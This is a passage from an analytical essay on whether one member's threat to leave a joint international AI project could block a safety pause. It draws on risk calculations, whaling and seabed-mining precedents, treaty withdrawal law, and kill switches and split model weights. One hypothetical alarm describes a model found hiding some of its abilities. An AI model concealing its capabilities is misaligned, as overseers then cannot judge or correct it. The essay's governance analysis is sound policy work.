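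That conclusion holds only if D is no more dangerous than the leader at the same capability, but the third premise is that D is more dangerous. Also, Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, though they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government that had left the project to avoid pausing might not pause when it caught up.

### Drawing others into a race

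D's exit could also change what governments outside the project do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that trying to reach advanced AI first could provoke a rival to do the same and erode safety standards on both sides. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, a hurried national programme in D might persuade Beijing that a race had begun. Chinese officials could not easily tell how strong the programme was, because governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles.

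The racing experiment offers some support for this kind of contagion. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, the odds of switching to unsafe development were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the link may not be causal, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the game.

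However, not all of this counts against pausing. If the joint project drops its pause to keep D, Beijing will see the world's largest AI project continue at full speed despite the project's own warnings. That may be at least as likely to provoke a race as a smaller programme outside.

### Whether inspections would make the race worse

If Armstrong and colleagues are right that knowledge increases the danger, the remaining members might be better off not knowing how close D was, because they would have less reason to hurry when D got close.

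Later work supports the opposite conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every discovery immediately all slow to the speed they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead and each bears all of the risk that its own research adds.

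These results conflict less than they seem to. Publishing discoveries removes the leader's advantage, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn who is ahead and keep their advantages. Those teams also choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot watch a rival and respond later, as a joint project could. Information about D would be valuable to the project's members mainly because it would let them stay paused until D came close.

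### Resuming when the former member gets close

The invented example assumes that A, B and C stay paused all year. Suppose instead that they watch D and resume training if D is about to reach the dangerous capability, which happens in half of all cases. Resuming exposes them to the same four points of risk as continuing would have. The result then depends on whether their restart prevents D from causing a catastrophe, perhaps because they reach the capability first and can defend themselves.

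If the restart always prevents D's catastrophe, the risk is 2% + (50% × 4%) = 4%. This is lower than the 6 per cent risk of continuing, so D loses its informal veto. If the restart never prevents it, both programmes are dangerous and the risk is 2% + (50% × 14%) = 9%. The remaining members would then do better to stay paused, at 7 per cent, and better still not to pause at all. A plan to pause and resume beats continuing only if the restart would prevent D's catastrophe in more than 60 per cent of the cases where D came close.

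Timing would make that difficult. The members have to detect D's progress, agree on a response and restart large training runs before D catches up. The time they have shrinks during the pause, because D's computing power keeps growing while the project's frontier stands still. In Gan's calculation, a follower that begins to advance at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that begins a year later needs 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7. If inspectors took ten months to discover the programme, they would be too late if it had begun to advance a year or more into the pause.

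Resuming early would also reduce what the pause achieved, since four months of safety research are worth less than twelve. An engineer might have to abandon a test halfway through because satellite images showed a new power line at D's data centre. The research already done would still make later training safer, but the members might restart too soon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first to build AGI would dominate everyone else. On that assumption, the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting even when a catastrophe would hit all sides.

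A known plan to resume would also affect D's decision. D could no longer expect a full year in which it trained models and the project did not, so leaving might be worth less than $60 billion to it. Once outside, however, D could end the pause by appearing close. A government that mainly wanted the joint project to resume training might therefore advertise or exaggerate its own progress.

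## Whether fear of an exit would stop a majority from pausing

Members that want a pause may give it up because they expect the dissenting member to leave. They can't be sure what it will do when they vote, so their decision depends on how likely they think an exit is and how much harm they expect from it. In the invented example, A, B and C should pause unless they put the chance of D's exit at 80 per cent or more.

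### How sure the majority must be

The example has so far assumed that A, B and C know whether D will leave. Suppose instead that they put the chance at *q*. If D stays through the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent, and if it leaves, the risk is 7 per cent. The expected risk of pausing, in percentage points, is

2(1 − *q*) + 7*q* = 2 + 5*q*

Continuing carries a risk of 6 per cent, so pausing is better when 2 + 5*q* is below 6, or when *q* is below 0.8. If D is as likely to leave as to stay, the risk of pausing is 4.5 per cent.

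The 0.8 is the benefit of a full pause divided by the harm of an exit. A full pause lowers the risk by four points compared with continuing, and D's exit adds five points to the risk of a pause. Governments seem to carry out only a minority of their exit threats, so a threat alone would rarely justify 80 per cent certainty that D would leave, though a finished data centre and a withdrawal law might.

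D only has to convince one of the other three, though. Each member has one vote and the pause needs three of the four, so it fails if A, B or C changes sides. Suppose A puts the chance of an exit at 60 per cent, B at 70 per cent and C at 85 per cent. The average is about 72 per cent, but C votes against the pause and defeats it. D would do best to concentrate on the most nervous government.

The other members might also give way sooner because they would lose money, staff and perhaps chips if D left. The example has ignored these losses. If A, B and C considered them as bad as two extra percentage points of risk, pausing would be better only when 2 + 7*q* was below 6, so the threshold would fall from 80 to about 57 per cent.

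### What a warning sign changes

Members would probably vote on a pause after an alarming test result, and that result would change their estimates of the risks. The table shows two examples of such a result.

| | Risk if all pause | Risk if the project continues | Risk if A, B and C pause and D leaves | Pausing is better if the chance of D's exit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2% | 6% | 7% | below 80% |
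| Only continuing looks more dangerous | 2% | 8% | 7% | anything up to 100% |
| Continuing and D's programme both look more dangerous | 2% | 9% | 12% | below 70% |

The second row might describe a test showing that the project's newest model has been hiding some of its abilities. If D has no copy of that model and would train a different kind of model, the result is weak evidence about D's programme. A, B and C should then pause even if they are certain that D will leave.

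In the third row, the alarm is about something any developer might produce, such as a model that can design a dangerous virus. The risk of continuing rises to 9 per cent. D's programme becomes twice as dangerous, so its exit adds ten points to the 2 per cent baseline instead of five. The risk of pausing is 2 + 10*q*, which is below 9 when *q* is below 0.7.

A, B and C have more reason to want a full pause than before the alarm, because it would now reduce risk by seven percentage points instead of four. But they should give way at a lower chance of exit, because the harm from an exit has doubled while the benefit of a full pause has grown by only three-quarters. If continuing carried a 10 per cent risk, the benefit would also have doubled, and the threshold for giving way would have stayed at 80 per cent.

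An alarm could have this effect if it showed that the capability was easier to reach than anyone had thought. D had a 50 per cent chance of reaching it during the pause. If researchers discovered that reaching it took a tenth of the expected computing power, D's chance might rise to nearly 100 per cent, which would nearly double the danger of its exit. The joint project was likely to reach the capability anyway, so the discovery would add much less to the risk of continuing.

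The same result might also make D more or less likely to leave. If its ministers believed the test, they might no longer want to train such models alone, and *q* would fall. But if they concluded that a decisive advantage was close, they might be more eager to leave.

### Pauses that nobody proposes

It is hard to find out how often a majority gives in to this fear. Suppose A's minister wants a twelve-month pause, learns in private that D would leave, and never proposes it. The minutes would show no proposal, threat or vote. The minister might instead propose a four-month halt to only the largest training runs, and D might vote for it. A historian would then find a unanimous decision and no sign of a dispute.

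Statistics on exits have a similar gap. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch 2021) discusses "excess zeros", the many cases in which a state stays despite disagreeing with the other members enough for researchers to predict an exit. Weyrauch attributes these cases to domestic politics, for instance a coalition partner that opposes leaving. But a state may also stay because the other members quietly dropped whatever it disliked, and the data would look the same.

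Panke and colleagues found that regional organisations often responded to exit threats and exits by strengthening their institutions. This suggests that majorities don't always give way. However, the researchers could study only the threats they knew about, and a majority that gave way early and in private would have left little evidence.

Dated drafts of pause proposals would be better evidence. If a proposed pause shrank from twelve months to four after a private meeting with D, with no new test results in that time, fear of an exit would be a likely reason. Diplomatic cables and private vote counts could confirm it. Researchers could also measure the gap between the pauses that the project's technical staff recommended and those that governments put to a vote, before and after D opened a large data centre. If the gap grew only for pauses that D opposed, D's better prospects outside the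 project would be a plausible cause. And if D left and the other members soon passed measures they had never proposed before, they had probably been holding back.

### The whaling moratorium of 1982

The International Whaling Commission, which administers a 1946 treaty on whaling, offers some evidence of this kind. It needs a three-quarters majority to change catch limits, and a government can exempt itself from a change by filing an objection within 90 days. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The commission describes this as a "pause" in *The 'moratorium'*.

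Japan had already made exit threats over narrower measures. In March 1982 it said it would leave and hunt without restrictions if the members banned all killing of sperm whales. The threat seemed likely to discourage a complete ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New drive to spare sperm whales*. The previous year, the members had exempted the North Pacific from a sperm whale ban and raised the quota for minke whales, the mainstay of Japan's industry, by more than 1,000, according to the Monitor's *Commission compromises to protect sperm whale*. At the July 1982 meeting, Japan and the Soviet Union warned that a general moratorium would break up the commission, according to the Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982).

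The best evidence that such threats influenced the outcome is a congressional staff report in the US House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). According to the report, some governments feared that the whaling states would all leave, and the moratorium's supporters had to compromise to get those governments' votes. The changes made during the week fit this account. On the first day, a committee that needed only a simple majority backed a two-year delay before the halt, by 19 to 6 with nine abstentions, but the final vote provided for three years. The members also set catch limits for 1983 about 6,000 whales higher than the committee had recommended, and only about 2,000 below the existing limit of some 14,000.

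The staff had been part of an American delegation that wanted the moratorium, so they had a reason to present the high quotas as unavoidable. The delay also had other purposes. Seychelles, which proposed it, said that most of the existing multi-year quotas would expire before the halt began and that the industry needed time to adjust. Still, the report is unusually direct evidence that fear of an exit changed a proposal. That fear did not prevent the halt, but it delayed it, and more whales were killed as a result.

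A similar compromise could defeat the purpose of an AI pause. Whalers could kill more whales during a three-year delay, but the species might later recover. If an AI project delayed a pause for even a few months, it might finish training the system that had caused the alarm.

The mass exit did not happen. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections instead, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. This may be one reason nobody needed to leave, since a government could keep both its seat and its whaling by objecting. Norway still has its exemption, and in 1993 it announced it would set its own quota, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did the same in stages in 1987 and 1988. American law had given Japan a strong reason to do so.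 A country that the US government certified as undermining the commission lost at least half its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could ban its fish products.

### Iceland's departure and return

Iceland filed no objection in 1982, so the moratorium applied to it. It kept killing whales for a few years under the treaty's exception for scientific research, then left the commission in 1992, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. That year Iceland, Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands formed a separate North Atlantic body. The Los Angeles Times (1992) wrote that the new body might weaken the commission's authority.

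Iceland later asked to return with a reservation that would exempt it from the moratorium. In 2001 the members rejected the reservation by 19 votes to none, with three abstentions, but 16 others refused to take part because they considered the vote illegal, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001). The International Whaling Commission (2002) announced that the members had accepted Iceland in October 2002 by 19 votes to 18. Iceland voted on its own membership, and its vote was decisive.

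To make its return easier, Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. According to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database, it would continue to forbid it after that while talks on new rules were making progress, though not indefinitely. After ten years outside, Iceland had obtained much the same exemption it could have had in 1982 by filing an objection.

The other members would have reason to fear that a government that left an AI project over one pause might later return with an exemption from all pauses. If they needed its chips or researchers, they might accept those terms, as a bare majority of the whaling commission did when Iceland rejoined.

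### Japan's repeated threats and its exit

Japan failed again to overturn the moratorium in 2007. Its chief delegate said Japan might withdraw, and Japan suggested it might set up a rival commission with like-minded countries, The Washington Times (2007) reported. Japan repeated the threat in June 2010, and CBS News' *25-Year Whaling Ban at Risk After Japan Warning* called such threats frequent. Members were then considering a compromise, which failed. It would have allowed limited commercial hunts for ten years, and in return the whaling states might have accepted lower catches, observers on some boats and a DNA register for tracing whale meat, according to The Independent.

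The majority would not make even small exceptions for Japan. For about 15 years, the commission had discussed letting four Japanese coastal communities catch 50 minke whales a year between them. In May 2002, 11 governments blocked a quota for native hunters in Alaska and the Russian region of Chukotka, and some of them cited the treatment of the Japanese communities as a reason. At a meeting in October, the members approved the native hunters' quota but rejected a Japanese resolution on the coastal catch by 19 votes to 16.

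In September 2018 Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and a procedure for setting new catch limits, and threatened to reconsider its membership if the commission made no progress. The proposal lost 41 to 27, with two abstentions (The Maritime Executive, *IWC Rejects Japan's Commercial Whaling Bid*, 2018). To win three-quarters of the 68 votes cast for or against, Japan would have needed 51, so 24 of its opponents would have had to change sides.

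The same voting rule had helped the whalers before 1982, when slightly more than a quarter of the votes could block a moratorium. Once the catch limits were zero, the same share could keep them there, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs report shows that the moratorium's supporters understood this advantage. An AI pause that lasted until a supermajority voted to end it would have the same protection. If members had to renew the pause every few months, the dissenting member would have a new chance at each vote to frighten the others into dropping it.

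Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the government had considered leaving many times, but that its foreign ministry had preferred to reform the commission from within. If the majority had concluded from decades of unfulfilled threats that Japan would never leave, it was wrong, but it isn't clear that the mistake did it much harm.

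After leaving the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019, Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and ended its Antarctic hunts. It said it would calculate catch limits by the commission's method (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2018), keep attending the scientific committee as an observer, and supply data from its catches (Government of Japan, *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC*, 2020). This was much milder than the unrestricted whaling it had threatened in 1982. Some experts thought that leaving let Japan save the money it had spent on Antarctic whaling while still taking a firm stand at home (Lincoln Daily News, *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC*). If the majority had given up the moratorium in 2018 for fear of what Japan would do outside the commission, it would have overestimated the harm.

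### Why whaling is easier to pause

A halt to whaling can achieve most of its purpose even if some countries refuse to join, because each whale spared is a gain for the majority even if others are killed. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986, when the moratorium took effect, and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), another campaign group. That is slightly less than 1,200 a year, about a twelfth of the worldwide commercial limit in 1982.

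An AI pause might achieve much less with the same proportion of holdouts. Japanese whaling may distress people in Australia, but it doesn't endanger them. If an AI pause stopped eleven-twelfths of all frontier training and the remaining twelfth produced a system that nobody could control, the damage could reach the countries that had paused as well as the one that had not.

The moratorium also required little sacrifice from many of the governments that voted for it, because they had no whaling industry. A, B and C, by contrast, would be halting their own training. Their companies might complain that D's companies were gaining customers, and their defence ministries might complain that D was gaining weapons.

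A closer parallel is an earlier dispute among countries that all hunted whales in the Antarctic. In 1958 the commission set a seasonal limit of 14,500 blue-whale units (one unit was one blue whale or two of the smaller fin whales). The Netherlands voted against the limit and then objected to it. Norway, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union responded by objecting too, according to the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics XLIV*. The Dutch refusal thus ended the limit for all five countries.

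The following year the same five countries failed to agree on national shares of the catch. Norway had given notice that it would leave, but promised to cancel it if they agreed in time, according to the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad* (1959). Japan withdrew its notice the day before it would have taken effect. Norway and the Netherlands left. Their fleets still kept to voluntary limits, and the total catch by factory-ship expeditions came to about 15,512 units, only 3 per cent above the commission's new limit of 15,000 (Committee for Whaling Statistics, *International Whaling Statistics XLVI*, 1961).

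The exits therefore did little damage that season, but the objections of 1958 are a warning for an AI project. If A, B and C paused and D left, one of the three might decide it could not stay paused while D trained, and the others might follow. A government that expected this would have less reason to vote for the pause.

### The dispute over seabed mining

In a current dispute over deep-sea mining, the pressure comes from a country that never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. More than 40 governments support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). These governments have some advantage because the authority has not finished its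 rules for commercial mining. Its governing council approved no mining in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported that the authority delayed the rules again in July.

The United States is not a party to the convention and denies that the authority can regulate American companies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up licences and permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 US law, according to the Solicitors Journal's *The United States’ Reactivation of Deep-Seabed Mining Under DSHMRA*. By September 2026 the administration planned to start issuing permits within months (Edstrom 2026, *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits*).

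The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, so it can't threaten to leave, but the members face a similar choice. If they wait, American companies may mine first under American rules. As of July 2026, this risk had not persuaded them to finish their own rules and open the seabed to mining. That is modest evidence that a majority can hold back while a powerful country goes ahead, though commercial mining had not begun and the members might change their minds once it did.

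The nearest thing to an exit from the International Seabed Authority came from a business, The Metals Company. Two of its subsidiaries hold contracts with the authority, and when the parent company sought American permission to mine the seabed, the authority began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. A joint AI project might face the same problem if its members voted to pause. Even if every member stayed, the company that develops the project's models could look for another government that would let it continue.

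### Other reasons a majority might not pause

A, B and C might reject a pause after D threatens to leave, but for a different reason. They may, for instance, have spent billions on a training run that is nearly finished. That money is gone whether they pause or not, so it should not affect the decision, although idle data centres and ageing chips would be real costs of pausing. Ministers who don't want to explain an abandoned run to their parliaments might find it easier to say they rejected the pause to keep the partnership together.

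A rival outside the project could also discourage a pause. Suppose a rival's programme adds three percentage points to the risk of any pause, but adds nothing if the project keeps training and stays ahead. Pausing then carries a 5 per cent risk if D stays and 10 per cent if it leaves, compared with 6 per cent for continuing. The chance of D leaving above which pausing is riskier than continuing falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

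In that case it may be impossible to say whether the rival or D stopped the pause. If D has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, pausing carries a risk of 7.5 per cent and the members continue. They would pause if there were no rival, because the risk would be 4.5 per cent, or if D were certain to stay, because it would be 5 per cent. So it takes both dangers to prevent the pause. If the rival added more than four points to the risk, the members would not pause even with D certain to stay, and D might get the credit for a decision it hadn't affected.

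Disputed evidence has a similar effect. If C suspects that the alarming test was faulty, it might put the risk of continuing at 3 per cent instead of 6. It would then vote against the pause at any chance of exit above 20 per cent, while A and B would do so only above 80 per cent. C would differ from its partners only in its opinion of the test, though it would appear more easily frightened. It might cite D's threat in public to avoid criticising the project's engineers.

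The members might also keep disagreeing after the science improved. According to the International Whaling Commission, the moratorium it adopted in 1982 reflected both uncertainty about safe catch limits and different attitudes to whaling. Its scientists spent more than eight years developing a new method for setting limits, which the commission accepted. But the members kept the moratorium while they argued about inspections, costs and animal welfare, and by 2006 the talks had reached an impasse. When Japan left, it complained that the commission had never properly carried out a review due by 1990.

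A government that opposed an AI pause could reasonably worry that its partners would extend the pause in the same way. It would then value staying less than if it trusted the twelve-month limit, so its threat to leave would be easier to believe.

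## Withdrawal rules and control of shared assets

Members could weaken exit threats by agreeing in the founding treaty how a member may leave and what it must leave behind. In the invented example, such rules could remove D's informal veto in two ways. If they reduced the value of leaving to D by more than $20 billion, D would rather stay through the pause. If they cut D's chance of reaching the dangerous capability from 50 per cent to below 40 per cent, the others would rather pause without D.

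### When a treaty has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules on withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, Article 56 permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

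Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A dissenting member could hardly use this article against the pause itself, because governments that set up a project partly to be able to pause must have foreseen one. A rival's progress might be a better argument. Finke suggests that Article 62 could apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the agreement's members, which could happen during a long pause.

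Article 56 is a weaker barrier than it looks. According to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), scholars still disagree about whether its presumption against withdrawal is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the convention. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Some governments have left organisations that had no exit clause. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. All four returned within a few years and agreed to be treated as if they had only stopped taking part. A similar return would do little to protect a pause in an AI project, since a member could train models through a twelve-month pause and then rejoin on the same terms.

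A ban on leaving would still give the other members a legal basis for penalizing a state that left, such as by withholding its share of the profits or refusing to return its investment, because its departure would be a breach. By contrast, Helfer explains that a state that withdraws lawfully can't face the treaty's own sanctions for doing so, and the others gain no right to break their obligations to it in return.

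A treaty can also prevent partial exit by not mentioning it. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a right to withdraw applies to the whole treaty unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. France made a partial exit from NATO in 1966, when it left the military arrangements but kept its seat. A member of an AI project would need a clause allowing it to take back its data centres and keep its vote, and the drafters could leave that clause out.

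### The "extraordinary events" clause

Arms control treaties usually allow conditional withdrawal. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain what those events are and give three months' notice, although Finke's appendix lists the notice period as six months.

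The condition does little to restrain a government, because the government itself decides whether it is met. Helfer cites the legal scholar Abram Chayes on the similar clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that clause, the withdrawing party alone decided whether the events were extraordinary, whether they concerned the treaty and whether they threatened its supreme interests. The United States left the treaty in 2002, arguing that it hindered defences against missiles from terrorists or rogue states.

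Other governments can refuse to accept a state's explanation for withdrawing. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed that decision, and then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but this did not prevent North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

If an AI project copied this clause, a dissenting member would decide for itself whether a pause was an extraordinary event, and would presumably say yes. The drafters could exclude decisions made under the treaty's own voting rules, but the member would then look for another event to cite, such as a rival's progress. The drafters could instead let an independent panel decide. Governments would dislike this, since most arms control treaties leave the judgment to the withdrawing state, but the review might delay a withdrawal by months even if the panel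 eventually agreed with the member.

### The exit terms in three AI texts

Three proposals for governing frontier AI treat withdrawal very differently.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the development of superintelligence | Limit the computing used to train a model | Build AGI jointly |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first |
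| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | None given |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months | None given |
| What a departing member must give up | Large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

Article XV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. In the 12 months before it leaves, a country must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI afterwards. It must either permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or move them to places approved by the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Monitoring would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a departing country would lose practically all its AI data centres.

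A country that left could also still face what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, a party to the agreement may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression.

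Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment. To show that a state can still face penalties after leaving, they cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a different emergency. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest known construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members need to be free of the agreement within that time to stay ahead. Four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit*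 (2010), so most of those agreements require longer notice. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

The two notice periods differ so much because they protect different governments. Finke's is short enough for a member to leave in time to meet an outside threat, while Article XV's is long enough for the remaining members to make the departing one harmless. A joint project worried about exit threats needs time to make a departing member harmless. If the project also has a serious rival, its members need to be able to leave quickly too.

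Forethought's draft treaty contains no withdrawal clause, though members could add one later with two-thirds of the votes. The draft describes the treaty as an interim arrangement and sets a deadline for replacing it. Without an exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would probably apply, and a departing member would have to argue that an interim arrangement implies a right to leave. Helfer notes a stricter reading, under which no state can leave a fixed-term treaty early unless the treaty has an exit clause. On that reading, a member that objected to a pause in 2030 might have no lawful way out until 2045.

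Forethought may not have got round to the subject, since the draft is a sketch in plain English. The draft also omits the kill switches and split model weights that the main text of the plan recommends. Governments that adopted it as it stands would be relying on Article 56 to stop a member that already had the computers from leaving.

### From limiting AI to building it together

The first two texts are agreements to restrict AI, so they would need changes before a joint project could use them. Under both, each party keeps its own chips and promises not to use them in certain ways. Members of a joint project would also own assets in common, so a departure would be more like the end of a business partnership.

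Member states would first have to settle who owns the machines. The project could keep legal title to every processor and rent only the building from the host government. A host that left would then have to return the machines or buy them at a price fixed in advance. Forethought's draft deals with part of this problem by giving the project ownership of the models and other intellectual property, wherever the work took place.

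Article XV would also require far too much of a joint project's members. The Netherlands would have to give up its advanced chipmaking equipment in order to leave, and no Dutch government would agree to that for a place in a research programme. A joint project could limit the duty to machines that it had paid for or supplied. Protective actions would suit a joint project no better, since it is hard to imagine Canada agreeing to let its allies bomb a data centre in Quebec, or believing that they would. Refusing to sell chips to a former member is a penalty that allies might actually impose.

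A joint project also shares research, which an agreement to limit AI need not do. If a departing member kept full access during a year-long notice period, it could spend that year collecting everything useful. Its access should therefore end on the day it gives notice, while its duties continue until the notice period ends. It should also lose its vote on the pause that day, since it would no longer have to live with the result.

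### Whether a notice period outlasts a pause

If the project requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, a member state that gives notice on the day a 12-month pause begins is not free to train until the day the pause ends, so it gains no training time by leaving.

Even a much shorter period could be enough in the invented example. Suppose D's 50 per cent chance of reaching the dangerous capability builds up evenly over the twelve months. With four months' notice, D has eight months outside the project and a chance of about 33 per cent. The risk of pausing without D is 2% + (33% × 10%), or about 5.3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for continuing, so A, B and C would pause. On these figures, any notice period longer than about two and a half months would end D's informal veto.

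This assumes that D does nothing useful while it waits. But D could spend the four months buying chips, hiring staff and planning its first training run, and might start its eight months well ahead of where it would otherwise be.

D might also give notice early. Warning signs often build over months, and a government that expects to lose the vote could file its notice at the first alarming test. It could also give notice every year as a precaution and cancel it each time, much as Japan and Norway gave notice during the whaling dispute of 1959 while they bargained over quotas. Ending a state's access and votes on the day it gives notice would discourage this.

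Pauses can also last longer than planned. The laws of war already address a similar problem. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, as Helfer describes, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict remains bound until peace is concluded and the release of protected persons is complete. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also keeps a withdrawing state bound until its conflict ends. An AI treaty could likewise say that no withdrawal takes effect during a pause.

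A majority could trap a member by repeatedly extending the pause, but a limit of perhaps 18 months on the withdrawal delay would prevent this. The limit would have to be in the treaty from the start, because a member that already felt trapped would not trust the majority to add one.

Long notice also gives a government time to reconsider, or voters time to replace it. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined after the country had been out for 107 days. When Trump returned to office, the three-year bar had expired, so the second exit took only a year.

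The waiting time can help the dissenting member too. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans point out in *Insuring the weak* that a state can give notice and use that time to renegotiate its terms. During a year's notice, every meeting of an AI project might turn into a discussion of what would persuade D to stay.

### Dividing the computers, the switches and the weights

Legal duties depend on the departing government's willingness to perform them. Technical controls could work without its cooperation by preventing any member from using the project's main assets alone. The simplest measure is to spread the data centres among the members. A host that leaves can then seize only what is on its own soil, which under Forethought's plan is half of the project's computing for the United States and about 6 per cent for the average smaller founder. Scher and colleagues also mention putting important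 facilities in third countries, where the other parties could confiscate or destroy them if one withdrew.

A shared shut-off control covers the machines that a host does seize. It could be a kill switch, which sends an order to stop, or a licence that expires. *Part III* of a series on AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an attached security processor that enforces agreed rules. Such a chip might need regular signed permission to keep running. A government that had taken over a data centre could block a kill switch by cutting the outside connections before the order arrived, but a licence would still expire.

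Forethought gives the leaders of all founding members access to the kill switches but does not say how many must act together. If one could do it alone, a member that opposed a pause could threaten to switch off the models that businesses were still using. If all nine had to agree, D could protect its own machines by refusing. Requiring six of the nine to agree would avoid both problems.

Forethought proposes a threshold of six for reading the encrypted model weights. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a key into nine parts so that any six can restore it but any five reveal nothing. But if four founders left together and kept their parts, the remaining five could not open the project's model. The treaty would need a rule requiring members to hand over their parts when they give notice, so that the others can divide a new key among themselves.

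Splitting the weights works best when nobody is running the model. A running model has to be decrypted somewhere, which gives the host a chance to copy it. A pause in deployment would remove that chance, but a pause only in training would not, because the model would keep running for customers.

| Measure | What a departing member loses | What it may keep | How mature the measure is |
|---|---|---|---|
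| Data centres spread across members | Machines in other countries | Machines on its own soil | Ordinary construction, though large training runs work better with chips close together |
| Kill switches or expiring licences | Use of the project's machines on its own soil | Older or national chips without the control | Mostly a proposal, with some parts in commercial use |
| Split weights | The finished model | A copy made while the model was running | Well-understood mathematics, but protecting a model in use is harder |

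Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that the hardware needed a lot of work. Companies were already using or developing some of the security features, mostly for commercial purposes, but commercial designs were unlikely to withstand a determined state. Governments would also worry that another member had planted hidden weaknesses, and physical protection against tampering is harder to verify than software. Aarne and Petrie think engineers could probably adapt existing software and chip designs, but governments may have to develop the tamper protection together from scratch. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think further controls need only a little technological investment. Neither view is based on a system that has survived a real attempt by a state to break it.

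Another drawback of shared controls is that they bind the members that stay. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that secretly finds a way around the rules built into everyone's chips. The others might need longer to unlock their own machines, which would increase the cheat's lead. They therefore think an agreement that lets governments check on each other and respond freely would probably be more stable. If A, B and C wanted to resume training because D was getting close, they could lose ground in the same way while they spent weeks collecting the signatures.

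None of these measures affects what people know. An engineer who returns to a national laboratory remembers which methods worked, and a duty of confidentiality is hard to enforce when her own government wants her to break it. The project can do more to influence where she works. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A joint project could similarly offer its staff contracts and residence permits that would continue if their country left, but it could do nothing about open-weight models.

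### Easy exit as a reason to join

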